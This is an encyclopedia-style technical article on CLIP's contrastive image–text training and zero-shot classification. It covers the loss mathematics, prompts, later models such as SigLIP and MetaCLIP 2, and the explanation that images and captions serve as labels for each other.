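# Contrastive language–image pretraining (CLIP) and the supervision-by-modality explanation of its zero-shot classification

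## How CLIP is trained and how it classifies without labelled examples

Contrastive language–image pretraining (CLIP), which OpenAI introduced in 2021, trains two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, to tell which text belongs to which image. They learn from a very large collection of pictures from the web, each with the text that accompanied it. After training, the two networks can sort pictures into categories that a user names in ordinary words, such as "dog" or "suspension bridge", without labelled examples of the task. This is called zero-shot classification. One explanation for this ability is that each image serves as a label for its text and each text as a label for its image. Rival explanations are structure already present in images and the breadth of the training data.

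### Labels, encoders and embeddings

A label is the answer stored with a training example, such as the word "terrier" with a particular photograph. Before CLIP, most image classifiers learned from such labels. ImageNet, the benchmark researchers most often use to compare them, has 1.28 million training photographs that crowd workers sorted into 1,000 categories. A network trained on them has one output per category and can give no other answer. To make it recognise another category, someone has to collect and label new pictures.

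Images on the web come with titles, captions and alt text (descriptions for readers who cannot see the image), which provide similar information without the cost of hiring annotators. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trace the idea of learning from such text back to 1999, when Mori and colleagues trained a model to predict the nouns and adjectives in documents that accompanied images. Results were poor for a long time. In 2017, Li and colleagues published Visual N-Grams, which scored each category by the probability of its name given the image. It reached 11.5% accuracy on ImageNet without using ImageNet's labels, while the best system with labels stood at 88.4% when the CLIP paper appeared. Radford and colleagues attribute much of the difference to scale. Recent attempts to learn from full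 sentences had used one or two hundred thousand images and a few days of computing, whereas systems that predicted hashtags or other fixed sets of noisy labels had used up to billions of images and years of processor time.

CLIP works with images and text, two kinds of data called modalities. For each modality it has an encoder, a neural network that turns one item into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same number of entries, and CLIP scales each one to length one, so an embedding amounts to a direction in a space of several hundred dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For vectors of length one, it is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In two dimensions, for example, the cosine similarity of (1, 0) and (0.6,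 0.8) is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Because both encoders produce embeddings in the same space, a computer can compare a photograph with a sentence this way.

### What CLIP trained on

Existing collections of captioned images were too small. Crowd workers wrote the descriptions for MS-COCO and Visual Genome, which had about 100,000 training photographs each. YFCC100M had 100 million, but many of the titles were automatic file names and many of the descriptions were camera settings. Radford and colleagues kept only the photographs with a title or description in English, which left 15 million, about as many as in the full version of ImageNet.

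CLIP's developers gathered 400 million image–text pairs from public sources on the internet. They searched using a list of 500,000 queries, which included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, pairs of words that occur together unusually often, the titles of Wikipedia articles with enough search traffic, and any remaining concepts in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They included an image if its text contained one of the queries, with a limit of 20,000 pairs per query.

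The cap keeps common subjects from dominating the dataset. OpenAI published only an outline of its procedure. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier project at Meta turned that outline into an explicit algorithm. The algorithm counts how many texts in the raw pool contain each query. If the count is below a threshold, it keeps every matching pair. If the count is above the threshold, it keeps each pair with a probability equal to the threshold divided by the count. At CLIP's threshold of 20,000, it would keep each pair with a probability of one in a hundred for a query found in two million texts, and all 300 pairs for a query found in 300 texts. If each pair counts towards one query only, CLIP's 400 million pairs average 800 for each of its 500,000 queries, and at most 20,000 queries can have reached the cap.

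CLIP is trained on images paired with whatever text came with them, without any check that the text describes the image. The text may be a description of the scene, a product name, or a remark that only the photographer's friends would understand.

### Two encoders and a matching task

Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict an image's caption word by word. Its language half had 63 million parameters and already used twice as much computation as its image encoder, yet the model learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a much simpler one that predicted which words the caption contained, ignoring their order. They attributed this to the variety of text that people write beside similar pictures, which makes a caption's exact words hard to predict. They then changed the simpler system's task to matching each image with its text as a whole, which made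 it another four times as efficient. Matching was therefore about twelve times as efficient as word-by-word captioning. They chose it for its training speed, not because of a theory of why matching should produce a classifier.

The team trained eight versions of CLIP with different image encoders. Five were ResNets, which slide small filters across the picture. The other three were Vision Transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and compute a representation of each patch from all the others. In the name ViT-L/14, "L" means large and 14 is the width of each patch in pixels. The text encoder is also a transformer. It takes at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), and CLIP uses its output at the end of the text to represent the whole text. A final linear step converts each encoder's output to a vector of the common length.

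Both encoders started from random weights, with no earlier training on ImageNet or text. The team trained them for 32 passes over the 400 million image–text pairs, a total of 12.8 billion pairs, or roughly 390,000 updates at CLIP's batch size of 32,768. The only image augmentation was a random square crop. Training the largest Vision Transformer took 12 days on 256 graphics processors. The team then trained it for one more pass over the data at a higher resolution, 336 pixels instead of 224. In the paper's results, "CLIP" refers to this final model.

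### The contrastive loss

Each training step starts with a batch of $N$ image–text pairs, which the encoders turn into image embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and text embeddings $y_1, \dots, y_N$. The cosine similarities $s_{ij} = x_i \cdot y_j$ form a square table. Row $i$ holds the similarities of image $i$ to every text, and column $j$ holds the similarities of text $j$ to every image. The true pairs lie on the diagonal. With 32,768 pairs, the table has more than a billion other entries, each for an image and another image's caption.

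The loss is the number that training drives down, and for CLIP it comes from reading this table in both directions. Along row $i$, the similarities become probabilities that each text is the one that belongs to image $i$:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

Down column $j$, they become probabilities that each image is the one that belongs to text $j$:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(s_{kj}/\tau)}$$

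The contrastive loss averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that fall on the true pairs:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \log p_{ii} + \log q_{ii} \right)$$

If every true pair had probability 1 in both directions, $L$ would be zero. If the encoders had learned nothing and all similarities were equal, each probability would be $1/N$ and the loss would be $\log N$, about 10.4 for CLIP's batches. The two halves of the sum measure different things. A bland caption such as "nice day" might suit hundreds of images in the batch about equally well, so its column probability would be low even if no other caption fit its image better.

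The symbol $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that sets how sharply differences in similarity turn into differences in probability. A small case shows how much depends on it. Take three pairs, and suppose that every true pair has a cosine similarity of 0.3 and every mismatched pair 0.2. At a temperature of 0.07, the right text for an image gets the probability

$$\frac{e^{0.3/0.07}}{e^{0.3/0.07} + 2e^{0.2/0.07}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-0.1/0.07}} \approx 0.68$$

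and each wrong text gets about 0.16. At a temperature of 0.01 the same calculation gives the right text about 0.9999. The embeddings have not moved at all. Since the table in this example is symmetric, the column probabilities come out the same.

In practice, CLIP's temperature stayed roughly between these two values. Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 and trained it along with the encoders' weights, so they didn't have to search for a good value by hand. They also capped $1/\tau$ at 100, which kept $\tau$ from falling below 0.01, because training became unstable without the cap.

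The probability also depends on batch size. If the batch had 32,768 pairs instead of three, with the same similarities of 0.3 for the right text and 0.2 for each wrong one, the right text would get a probability of only about 0.00013 at the starting temperature, because it would compete with 32,767 wrong texts. At a temperature of 0.01, it would get about 0.40. A larger batch therefore makes the task harder, since the right text needs a larger similarity margin to reach the same probability at a given temperature.

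How a training step shifts the embeddings follows from the derivative of the loss. For the row of image $i$,

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_{ii})}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ij} - \delta_{ij}}{\tau}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 for the true text and 0 for all others. Each wrong text therefore moves away from the image in proportion to the probability it currently holds. Beside a photograph of a terrier, a caption about tax law has almost no effect, while a caption about a spaniel has a large one. Most of the learning comes from near misses, and a bigger batch contains more of them.

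The loss assumes that only one text in the batch fits a given image, which is often false. If two photographs of terriers are in the same batch, training pushes each away from the other's caption, although either caption might fit both. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) call this assumption noisy and imperfect in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*. Training works anyway, presumably because such cases are a small share of the billion comparisons in a batch.

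### From matching to classification

Classification with CLIP needs no further training. It reuses the matching test, with sentences about the classes in place of captions from the web:

1. For each class, write one or more prompts, which are texts that could plausibly accompany a picture of that class, such as "a photo of a dog".
2. Run every prompt through the text encoder. Average the embeddings of each class's prompts and scale the average back to length one, so that each class has a single vector.
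3. Run the image through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and each class vector, and choose the class with the highest.

If $x$ is the image's embedding and $w_c$ is the vector for class $c$, CLIP chooses the class $c$ for which $x \cdot w_c$ is largest. Dividing the similarities by a temperature and applying a softmax would turn them into probabilities without changing their order, so the temperature, though important in training, does not affect which class is chosen.

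The last step has the form of a linear classifier, which stores one weight vector per class and picks the class whose vector gives the highest score. CLIP's text encoder produces these weights from sentences, whereas an ordinary linear classifier learns them from labelled images. A user can therefore add or change classes by writing new sentences. The text encoder computes the vectors once for each set of classes. Classifying an image then takes one run of the image encoder and a comparison of its output with each class vector.

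Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" to describe performance on a dataset from which the model has had no training examples, whereas earlier work on images usually used the term for recognising categories that were absent from training. CLIP had surely been trained on pictures of dogs paired with the word "dog". ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, and WordNet's concepts were on the list of queries, so the search covered captions that name those classes. Researchers dispute how much of CLIP's accuracy this coverage explains.

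### Prompts

The procedure needs no labelled images, but it does need usable class names, which dataset makers had rarely given much thought. Many datasets label each image with a number and keep the names in a separate file. Two datasets, one of flowers and one of German traffic signs, appeared to have been released without any names.

A class name on its own can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has two classes named "crane", one for the construction machine and one for the bird. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" means a breed of dog, but a text encoder cannot rule out the athlete from that word alone. Single words are also unusual inputs for CLIP's encoder, because most texts in its training data were sentences.

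A template eases both problems. Replacing the bare class name with "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging over 80 different templates, including "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", added another 3.5 points. Across 36 datasets, prompts raised accuracy by almost 5 points on average, about as much as Radford and colleagues gained from four times as much computation with bare class names. Because the templates are combined by averaging their embeddings, classifying an image with 80 templates takes no more computation than with one, once the averages are computed.

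Some of the best templates were specific to a dataset. Adding "a type of pet" after the name helped with pets, and saying that the photo came from a satellite helped with satellite pictures. When the task was to read text in an image, putting quotation marks around the word or number improved the results. These changes bring the prompt closer to what a person might have written beside such a picture. They also mean that a zero-shot score depends partly on the prompt writer's skill. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) finds that wording still strongly affects accuracy in recent models. It also notes that the usual ImageNet test replaces WordNet's class names with a revised list that gives higher scores.

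### The first results

CLIP reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, up from 11.5% for Visual N-Grams. This matched the original ResNet-50, a mid-2010s network trained on all 1.28 million labelled photographs. The correct class was among CLIP's top five answers 95% of the time.

The jump reflects resources as well as method. According to Radford and colleagues, CLIP used ten times as much data as Visual N-Grams, its image model needed nearly 100 times as much computation per prediction, and its training probably took more than 1,000 times as much computation. CLIP also used the transformer, a type of network that did not exist when Visual N-Grams came out. In a closer comparison, Radford and colleagues trained a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder from scratch on the same photographs as Visual N-Grams. It matched the older system's ImageNet accuracy within a day on a single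 graphics processor. The method therefore explains some of the jump, but its share can't be worked out from the headline figures.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* also compares zero-shot CLIP with a linear classifier trained on ResNet-50 features and each dataset's own labels. CLIP won on 16 of 27 datasets, including ImageNet. It led by more than 20 percentage points on car models and dishes of food, but trailed by more than 10 on flowers and types of aircraft. The paper tentatively attributes this spread to differences in how much each subject appears in the two systems' training data. CLIP led by 14.5 points on Kinetics700, a collection of video clips of human actions, perhaps because captions contain verbs and ImageNet's labels are nearly all nouns. It did badly at counting objects and at several specialised tasks, such as detecting tumours in tissue.

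On average, zero-shot CLIP also matched a classifier trained on CLIP's own embeddings with four labelled images per class. Radford and colleagues suggest this is because a sentence states the concept directly, while a single photograph shows many things and leaves unclear which one the label refers to. The number of labelled images per class needed to match the zero-shot classifier varied from less than one to 184, with a median of 5.4.

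A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled embeddings from an encoder whose weights stay fixed. When trained on full sets of labels, linear probes on CLIP's image encoder scored 10 to 25 points above CLIP's zero-shot classifier on most datasets. The two scores had a correlation of 0.82 across datasets, but the zero-shot score came within about 3 points of the probe's on only five. So for most tasks, the image embeddings supported better classification than the prompts achieved.

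### The sigmoid loss and CLIP's successors

The contrastive loss has a practical drawback: no probability in the table is available until the whole row or column is. When a batch is spread over hundreds of processors, they must exchange all their embeddings and hold a very large table in memory. Zhai and colleagues removed this dependence in SigLIP, a version of CLIP that treats each entry in the table as a separate yes-or-no question: do this image and this text belong together? The loss is

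$$L_{\text{sig}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij} + b)\right)}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, $t$ does the work of $1/\tau$, and $b$ is a learned offset. (The sign of $b$ follows their pseudocode. Their printed formula has it the other way round, which does not fit the starting value they give.) The offset is there because nearly all the answers are "no". Training starts with $t = 10$ and $b = -10$, so a pair with a similarity near zero has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 of being a match. The true rate in a batch of 32,768 is 1 in 32,768. Without the offset, the early updates would go mostly into correcting a gross overestimate.

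"Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training" reports that the sigmoid loss did clearly better than the contrastive loss in batches smaller than about 16,000 pairs, and that the gap closed as batches grew. SigLIP did best at about 32,000 pairs and the contrastive loss at 98,000, while batches of 307,000 made both worse. In practice, SigLIP needed less time and hardware to train. One model reached 73.4% on ImageNet after five days on 32 of Google's TPU chips, whereas CLIP would have taken about ten days on 256 TPU cores of the previous generation. SigLIP classifies images as CLIP does, using cosine similarities between images and text prompts.

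*LeVLJEPA* (2026) describes a model trained without mismatched pairs. It learns only to predict the embedding of one member of a true pair from the other, with an added term that controls how the embeddings spread out. The model can still classify images from class names. When trained on a large web dataset, it performs worse than CLIP and SigLIP with the same image encoder. On a smaller dataset, with batches of 2,048, all three perform about equally well. Training with mismatched pairs therefore improves zero-shot classification, at least at scale, but is not necessary for it.

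SigLIP 2, from Google DeepMind, is the most widely compared of CLIP's direct successors. In *SigLIP 2* (2025), Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues trained it on 10 billion images with text in 109 languages. They kept the sigmoid loss and added a decoder that writes captions and locates objects during training. For the last fifth of the run, they also added two tasks that use images alone: matching a partial view of a picture to the whole, and filling in the features of hidden patches. The model scores 85.0% on ImageNet. Its variants also take the top places in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tests image encoders as components of language models that accept pictures.

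Meta's *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) kept CLIP's contrastive loss but changed almost everything else about the training. It used 5.4 billion pairs in batches of 131,000, low-resolution images first and larger ones later, heavier cropping, and a final stage on 22 million videos with model-written captions. Accuracy reached 85.4%, of which the videos account for 0.2 points. In one test, doubling the batch from 32,000 to 64,000 raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which seems at odds with SigLIP's finding that batches beyond 32,000 bring little improvement. But the same change doubled the number of training examples, so the gain may not be due to the batch size.

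MetaCLIP 2, by Chuang and colleagues, keeps CLIP's design as far as possible and extends query balancing to captions in more than 300 languages. The extra languages lowered accuracy on English class names with ViT-L/14, the largest size OpenAI had used, but raised it from 80.5% to 81.3% with the next size up, ViT-H/14.

Two systems from 2026 combine CLIP-style training with other methods. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that first learns to reconstruct hidden parts of images, then to predict hashtags, and finally to match images to captions. Its training data are mainly Facebook and Instagram posts, plus image–text pairs from Meta's MetaCLIP collection. Its zero-shot accuracy is 83.3%. The paper's headline figure of 89.3% is for a linear probe trained with ImageNet's labels, so it is not comparable with zero-shot results. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues,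 2026) describes a model designed to match words to regions of an image as well as to the whole image. It reaches 80.7% zero-shot accuracy with 116 million training images, less than a third as many as CLIP used, but the images came from a filtered collection and had extra captions written by other models.

| Model | Image encoder | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
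| CLIP (2021) | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 76.2% | Radford and colleagues |
| SigLIP (2023) | So400m/14 | 83.2% | Tschannen and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | g/16 | 85.0% | Tschannen and colleagues |
| Perception Encoder (2025) | G/14 | 85.4% | Bolya and colleagues |
| MetaCLIP 2 (2025) | ViT-H/14 | 81.3% | Chuang and colleagues |
| Xray-Visual (2026) | ViT-H | 83.3% | Mishra and colleagues |
| TIPSv2 (2026) | g/14 | 80.7% | Cao and colleagues |

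Perception Encoder had the highest ImageNet score in the comparison that Cao and colleagues published in April 2026. CoCa, an older proprietary model from Google, scored higher, at 86.3%, but its training included an internal Google dataset that Bolya and colleagues think was probably tuned for ImageNet. Model size accounts for only part of the progress since 2021. The image encoder in the largest Perception Encoder has 1.9 billion parameters, about six times as many as CLIP's, but a smaller version with about as many parameters as CLIP's scores 83.5%. The smaller version learned to imitate the large one's outputs, and it takes images at 336 pixels, as the best CLIP model does.

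Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels in ImageNet. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* tested several models under one protocol on both the original validation images and a version with cleaner labels. With the cleaner labels, CLIP's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 87.1% and SigLIP 2's from 85.0% to 92.9%, which narrowed the gap between them from 8 points to 5.8.

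## The explanation that images and texts serve as labels for each other

Training a classifier requires examples labeled with the right answers. The supervision-by-modality explanation holds that CLIP's training data already contain these labels, because the image and text in each pair serve as labels for each other. If so, learning to match images with texts is a form of learning to classify, and zero-shot classification repeats the training task with a different list of texts.

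### Each batch as a classification task

The form of the contrastive loss supports this explanation. In row $i$ of the similarity table, the probabilities add up to one and exactly one text is correct, so the row is a classification of image $i$ with the batch's texts as the classes. Its penalty, $-\log p_{ii}$, is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers on ImageNet. Each column is likewise a classification of one text, with the batch's images as the classes. In Radford and colleagues' pseudocode, the labels for both rows and columns are the row numbers, which record only which image came with which text.

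Radford and colleagues describe each training step as work on a randomly assembled dataset of 32,768 classes, each defined by a text and containing one example. CLIP trained on roughly 390,000 such datasets. In this respect, ImageNet classification is another task of the same kind, with only 1,000 classes.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" also describes the text encoder as a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another. The text embeddings in a batch are the weight vectors of a linear classifier, and training adjusts the text encoder to produce classifiers that work well. Elhoseiny and colleagues had generated classifiers from natural language by 2013, and Lei Ba and colleagues built a zero-shot image classifier of CLIP's form in 2015. This reading explains why CLIP can classify without further training, but it doesn't explain why the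 prompt "a photo of a dog" should produce a weight vector that suits dogs in general, when every class in training had a single example.

### One update on each side

The gradient of the loss shows what the encoders learn from a pair. The entry $s_{ij}$ of the similarity table belongs to row $i$ and column $j$, so it affects the loss through both:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ij} + q_{ij} - 2\delta_{ij}}{2N\tau}$$

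Here $\delta_{ij}$ is again 1 for a true pair and 0 otherwise. Since $s_{ij} = x_i \cdot y_j$, a small change in the image embedding $x_i$ alters every entry in its row, and $y_j$ gives the rate for entry $j$. Adding up the row gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{2N\tau}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N} (p_{ij} + q_{ij})\, y_j - 2y_i\right)$$

Training moves $x_i$ the opposite way, towards its own text and away from a weighted sum of all the texts in the batch. (Scaling to length one cancels any movement along $x_i$ itself.) The row's share of this movement is $y_i - \sum_j p_{ij} y_j$, the true text minus the average of the batch's texts weighted by $p_{ij}$. Ki and Chung (2026), in *InfCLIP*, call this difference the centred text embedding and point out that it nearly vanishes once $p_{ii}$ is close to 1, so a pair the model already matches confidently contributes almost nothing. In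 the column's share, the weights $q_{ij}$ need not add up to one. An image that fits many captions in the batch has a large weight in many columns, and the update pushes it away from all those captions.

The formula for a text embedding is the mirror image:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_j} = \frac{1}{2N\tau}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_{ij} + q_{ij})\, x_i - 2x_j\right)$$

Only text embeddings appear as directions in the first formula, and only image embeddings in the second. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) also observes that repulsion in CLIP's loss acts across modalities but not within them. Other images influence, through the weights $q_{ij}$, how far each text pushes or pulls $x_i$, but two images never repel each other directly. They move apart because their captions differ, which is the most exact sense in which text serves as the label for images.

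A batch of two pairs shows both sides at work. Suppose one photograph shows a terrier and the other a spaniel, each caption names the breed, and embeddings have only two entries. The image encoder cannot yet tell the photographs apart and places both at (1, 0). The text encoder places the terrier caption at (0.8, 0.6) and the spaniel caption at (0.8, −0.6). All four similarities are 0.8, so every probability is one half. For the terrier photograph, the sum in the brackets is

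$$y_1 + y_2 - 2y_1 = y_2 - y_1 = (0, -1.2)$$

Training therefore moves this photograph upwards, towards its own caption, and moves the spaniel photograph downwards. The first entry cancels out because both captions share it.

The captions don't move in this step because the photographs have identical embeddings, which give the captions no direction to move in. Suppose the step moves the photographs to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and scaling then shortens these vectors slightly. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of the right caption rises from 0.50 to 0.77. Now that the captions have separated the photographs, the photographs can serve as labels for the captions, and the terrier caption has a gradient too. Its sum is about $0.47\,(x_2 - x_1)$, or (0, −0.09), so the next step moves the caption upwards, further from the spaniel photograph.

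### From pairs to classes

Each change to the encoders' weights during training affects many embeddings. Ki and Chung use an approximation from the theory of very wide networks, in which an update for one image shifts the embedding of another in the same direction, by an amount that depends on how similar the two images already are to the encoder. The embedding of a dog photograph therefore moves in response to that photograph's caption and, in part, to the captions of all photographs that the encoder treats as similar.

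In the simplest case, the encoder gives a thousand dog photographs the same embedding. The row shares of their updates then add up to a thousand times the difference between their average caption embedding and the expected one. One caption mentions a beach, another a birthday, another the dog's name. If these details are unrelated, they largely cancel in the average, since the average of a thousand unrelated unit vectors has a length of only about 0.03. What remains is mainly what the captions share, "dog".

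Learning this common part lowers the loss substantially. Suppose one caption in a hundred mentions a dog, which makes about 328 in a batch of 32,768. An image encoder that has learned nothing has a row loss of log 32,768, or 10.4, for each photograph. If it can recognise dogs but cannot tell one dog from another, 328 candidate captions remain for each dog photograph, and the loss falls to log 328, or 5.8. This reduction of 4.6 applies to every dog photograph in every batch, whereas learning that one particular dog is called Biscuit helps with only a single pair.

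"Dog" has this value only because most of the batch is about something else. In the terrier and spaniel example, both captions were about dogs, so the shared part cancelled. In a mixed batch, the expected caption for a dog photograph at first contains little about dogs, so the update points strongly towards "dog". Once the encoder recognises dogs, the expected caption is mostly about dogs too, and what remains of the update concerns differences between dog captions, such as breed and setting. The update therefore emphasises broad categories early in training and finer ones later.

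Text embeddings get their directions from images, just as image embeddings get theirs from captions. The direction for "dog", for example, comes from photographs of dogs. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) analyses a simplified case with fixed image embeddings, one adjustable text vector per class and a penalty on the size of the vectors. The loss then has a single best solution, in which each class's text vector is proportional to the sum of the embeddings of that class's images minus weighted sums of image embeddings, where the weights reflect the model's current predictions.

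Ki and Chung provide some evidence that these interactions matter in practice. They scored each pair in CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images, by how strongly its gradient interacts with those of target examples. When they removed the highest-scoring tenth and trained new models from scratch, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 16.4% to 9.2%, whereas removing a random tenth lowered it only to 15.0%. The result fits the account of how captions add up across similar images. But high-scoring pairs also tend to show ImageNet's own concepts, so the coverage explanation would lead us to expect the same drop.

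### The score that training aims for

The gradient describes single steps. The best possible score for the whole task follows from Bayes' rule, with $x$ now standing for an image itself and $t$ for a text. Let $p(t)$ be the probability of drawing text $t$ from the training data at random, and $p(t \mid x)$ its probability given that it accompanies image $x$. A batch contains one text that really came with $x$, in an unknown position, and $N-1$ texts drawn at random. If the true text is in position $i$, the probability of seeing these texts is $p(t_i \mid x)$ times the product of $p(t_k)$ over all the others. Dividing by the product of $p(t_k)$ over the whole batch leaves the ratio $r_i = p(t_i \mid x)/p(t_i)$. Since every position is equally likely beforehand,

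$$P(\text{text } i \text{ is the true one} \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_N) = \frac{r_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j}$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. CLIP's row probabilities have the same form as the true ones, with $\exp(s/\tau)$ in place of $r$, so the two are equal when $\exp(s/\tau)$ is proportional to $r$. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced this kind of loss under the name InfoNCE, derives this result for one direction and notes that it does not depend on the number of mismatched examples.

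The rows alone leave some freedom. Multiplying all of an image's ratios by the same factor changes none of its row probabilities, so the score can include any term that depends only on the image. The columns allow any term that depends only on the text. A score that is optimal for both has room only for a constant:

$$\frac{s(x,t)}{\tau} = \log \frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)} + \text{constant}$$

*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states this result for CLIP's two-way loss. The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. It is positive when an image and a text occur together more often than chance, and negative when less often. The freedom in the rows does not affect classification, because a term that depends only on the image cannot change which text scores highest for it. The freedom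 in the columns could change the ranking of prompts, so a model trained on columns alone would not be guaranteed to classify images correctly.

SigLIP's yes-or-no loss leads to the same score with a known constant. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives this constant as the logarithm of the odds that a randomly chosen entry in the table is a true pair. SigLIP's starting offset roughly matches that value.

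Ranking prompts by this score classifies images because $p(x,t)/(p(x)p(t))$ equals $p(x \mid t)/p(x)$. For a given image, $p(x)$ is the same for every prompt, so the highest-scoring prompt is the one that makes the image most likely. Dividing by the frequency of the text also keeps common captions from scoring highest just because they are common. Suppose "a photo of a dog" makes up one in 10,000 captions overall and one in 100 captions beside pictures of otterhounds, while "a photo of an otterhound" makes up one in 100 million overall and one in 10,000 beside those pictures. The general caption is a hundred times more likely to accompany an otterhound, but the specific caption scores higher because its ratio is 10,000 and the general caption's is 100.

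The same division can cause mistakes. *Contrasting with Symile* (2024) gives the example of a patient with a temperature of 101 degrees Fahrenheit, who has a 75% probability of disease A and a 25% probability of disease B. Disease A affects 80% of all patients and B only 20%. The ratios are 0.94 for A and 1.25 for B, so the contrastive score is higher for the less likely disease. Adding the logarithm of each class's frequency to its score corrects this. *Contrasting with Symile* argues that CLIP does well without the correction because the class is usually nearly certain given the image. CLIP also doesn't need the correction in a test where all classes are equally common, such as ImageNet's, because it would add the same amount to every score.

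Uesaka and colleagues extend the argument from single prompts to averaged ones. Their linear classifier uses the average embedding of each class's prompts as its weights, as CLIP does, and adds the logarithm of the prompts' total frequency to the class's score. If the encoders have reached the best score, this classifier comes close to the best possible classifier, provided the prompts relate to the classes in the right way. Real encoders only approximate that score, partly because a product of two vectors with a few hundred entries cannot reproduce every pattern of co-occurrence. If the learned score is always within $\Delta$ of the best score, the classifier's cross-entropy loss changes by at most $2\Delta$.

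*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) concludes that the benefit of contrastive training comes from learning the ratios needed to rank prompts. Many researchers had instead credited mutual information, the total amount that each input reveals about the other, because lowering the loss also raises a lower bound on it. The paper calls this explanation a misconception. In its experiments, several losses gave similarly useful representations whether or not they estimated mutual information accurately.

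### Earlier forms of the idea

The idea that two sources can supervise each other is much older than CLIP. In 1992 Becker and Hinton trained two networks on neighbouring patches of stereo images so that each network's output carried information about the other's. The networks learned to detect depth, which the patches had in common, without any labels.

De Sa's *Learning Classification with Unlabeled Data* (1994) gave the explanation in almost its present form. The sight of a cow often comes with a "moo", even though nobody labels the sight with the word "cow". The output of a network that processes the sound can serve as a label for the network that processes the image, and vice versa. De Sa's algorithm reduced how often the two networks disagreed by using each network's current output as the label for the other.

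These labels are often wrong early in training, but de Sa explained why they can still help. Suppose the sound network mislabels a fraction $a$ of one class and a fraction $b$ of the other. The image network then learns from two mixed groups. If $a$ and $b$ are about equal, the boundary that best separates these groups is close to the true one.

De Sa tested the algorithm on recordings of ten vowels from 75 speakers. The two "senses" were two streams of examples from the same recordings, matched by vowel. Accuracy reached 76%, compared with 72% for a method that grouped the sounds within each stream and then received the best possible labels for the groups. When De Sa instead paired each vowel in one stream with a randomly chosen vowel in the other, accuracy rose to 79%, almost equal to the 80% of a related algorithm trained with true labels. Vowels that sound alike in one stream now usually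 had partners that were easy to tell apart, so each network received more reliable labels for the vowels that were hard to distinguish in its own stream.

Blum and Mitchell's co-training (1998) applied the idea to web pages. One classifier used the words on a page, and the other used the words in links to it. Starting from a few pages that people had labelled, each classifier labelled further pages for the other. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester later proved that, under suitable independence conditions, the rate at which two such classifiers disagree puts an upper limit on either one's error.

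These systems needed a fixed set of classes. Joulin and colleagues came closer to CLIP in 2016 by training an image network to predict which words appeared in a photograph's title, description and hashtags. Its features transferred to other tasks about as well as those of a network trained on ImageNet, but only the text served as a label. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues introduced ConVIRT, which used the two-way contrastive loss on medical images and their reports. Radford and colleagues describe CLIP as a simplified ConVIRT trained from scratch on far more data.

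### Other ways to use text as a label

Radford and colleagues compared three ways of using text to supervise images: predicting a caption word by word, predicting its unordered words, and matching captions to images. All three systems could classify without labelled examples, although they learned at very different speeds. Text-to-image labelling therefore accounts for much of the zero-shot ability, even without the reverse direction. Matching learned four times as fast as predicting unordered words, which fits the argument about averages, since matching does not penalise a model for failing to guess a caption's incidental wording. But the change to matching also added the column half of the loss and the mismatched pairs, so the fourfold gain does not show how much mutual labelling contributes.

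*Non-Contrastive Learning Meets Language-Image Pre-Training*, by Zhou, Dong and colleagues, introduces nCLIP, a more literal version of mutual labelling. Each encoder assigns its input a probability distribution over 32,768 clusters with no preset meaning. The distributions for a matched image and text serve as training targets for each other, and training uses no mismatched pairs. Two extra loss terms favour confident assignments for each item and the use of all clusters across the batch.

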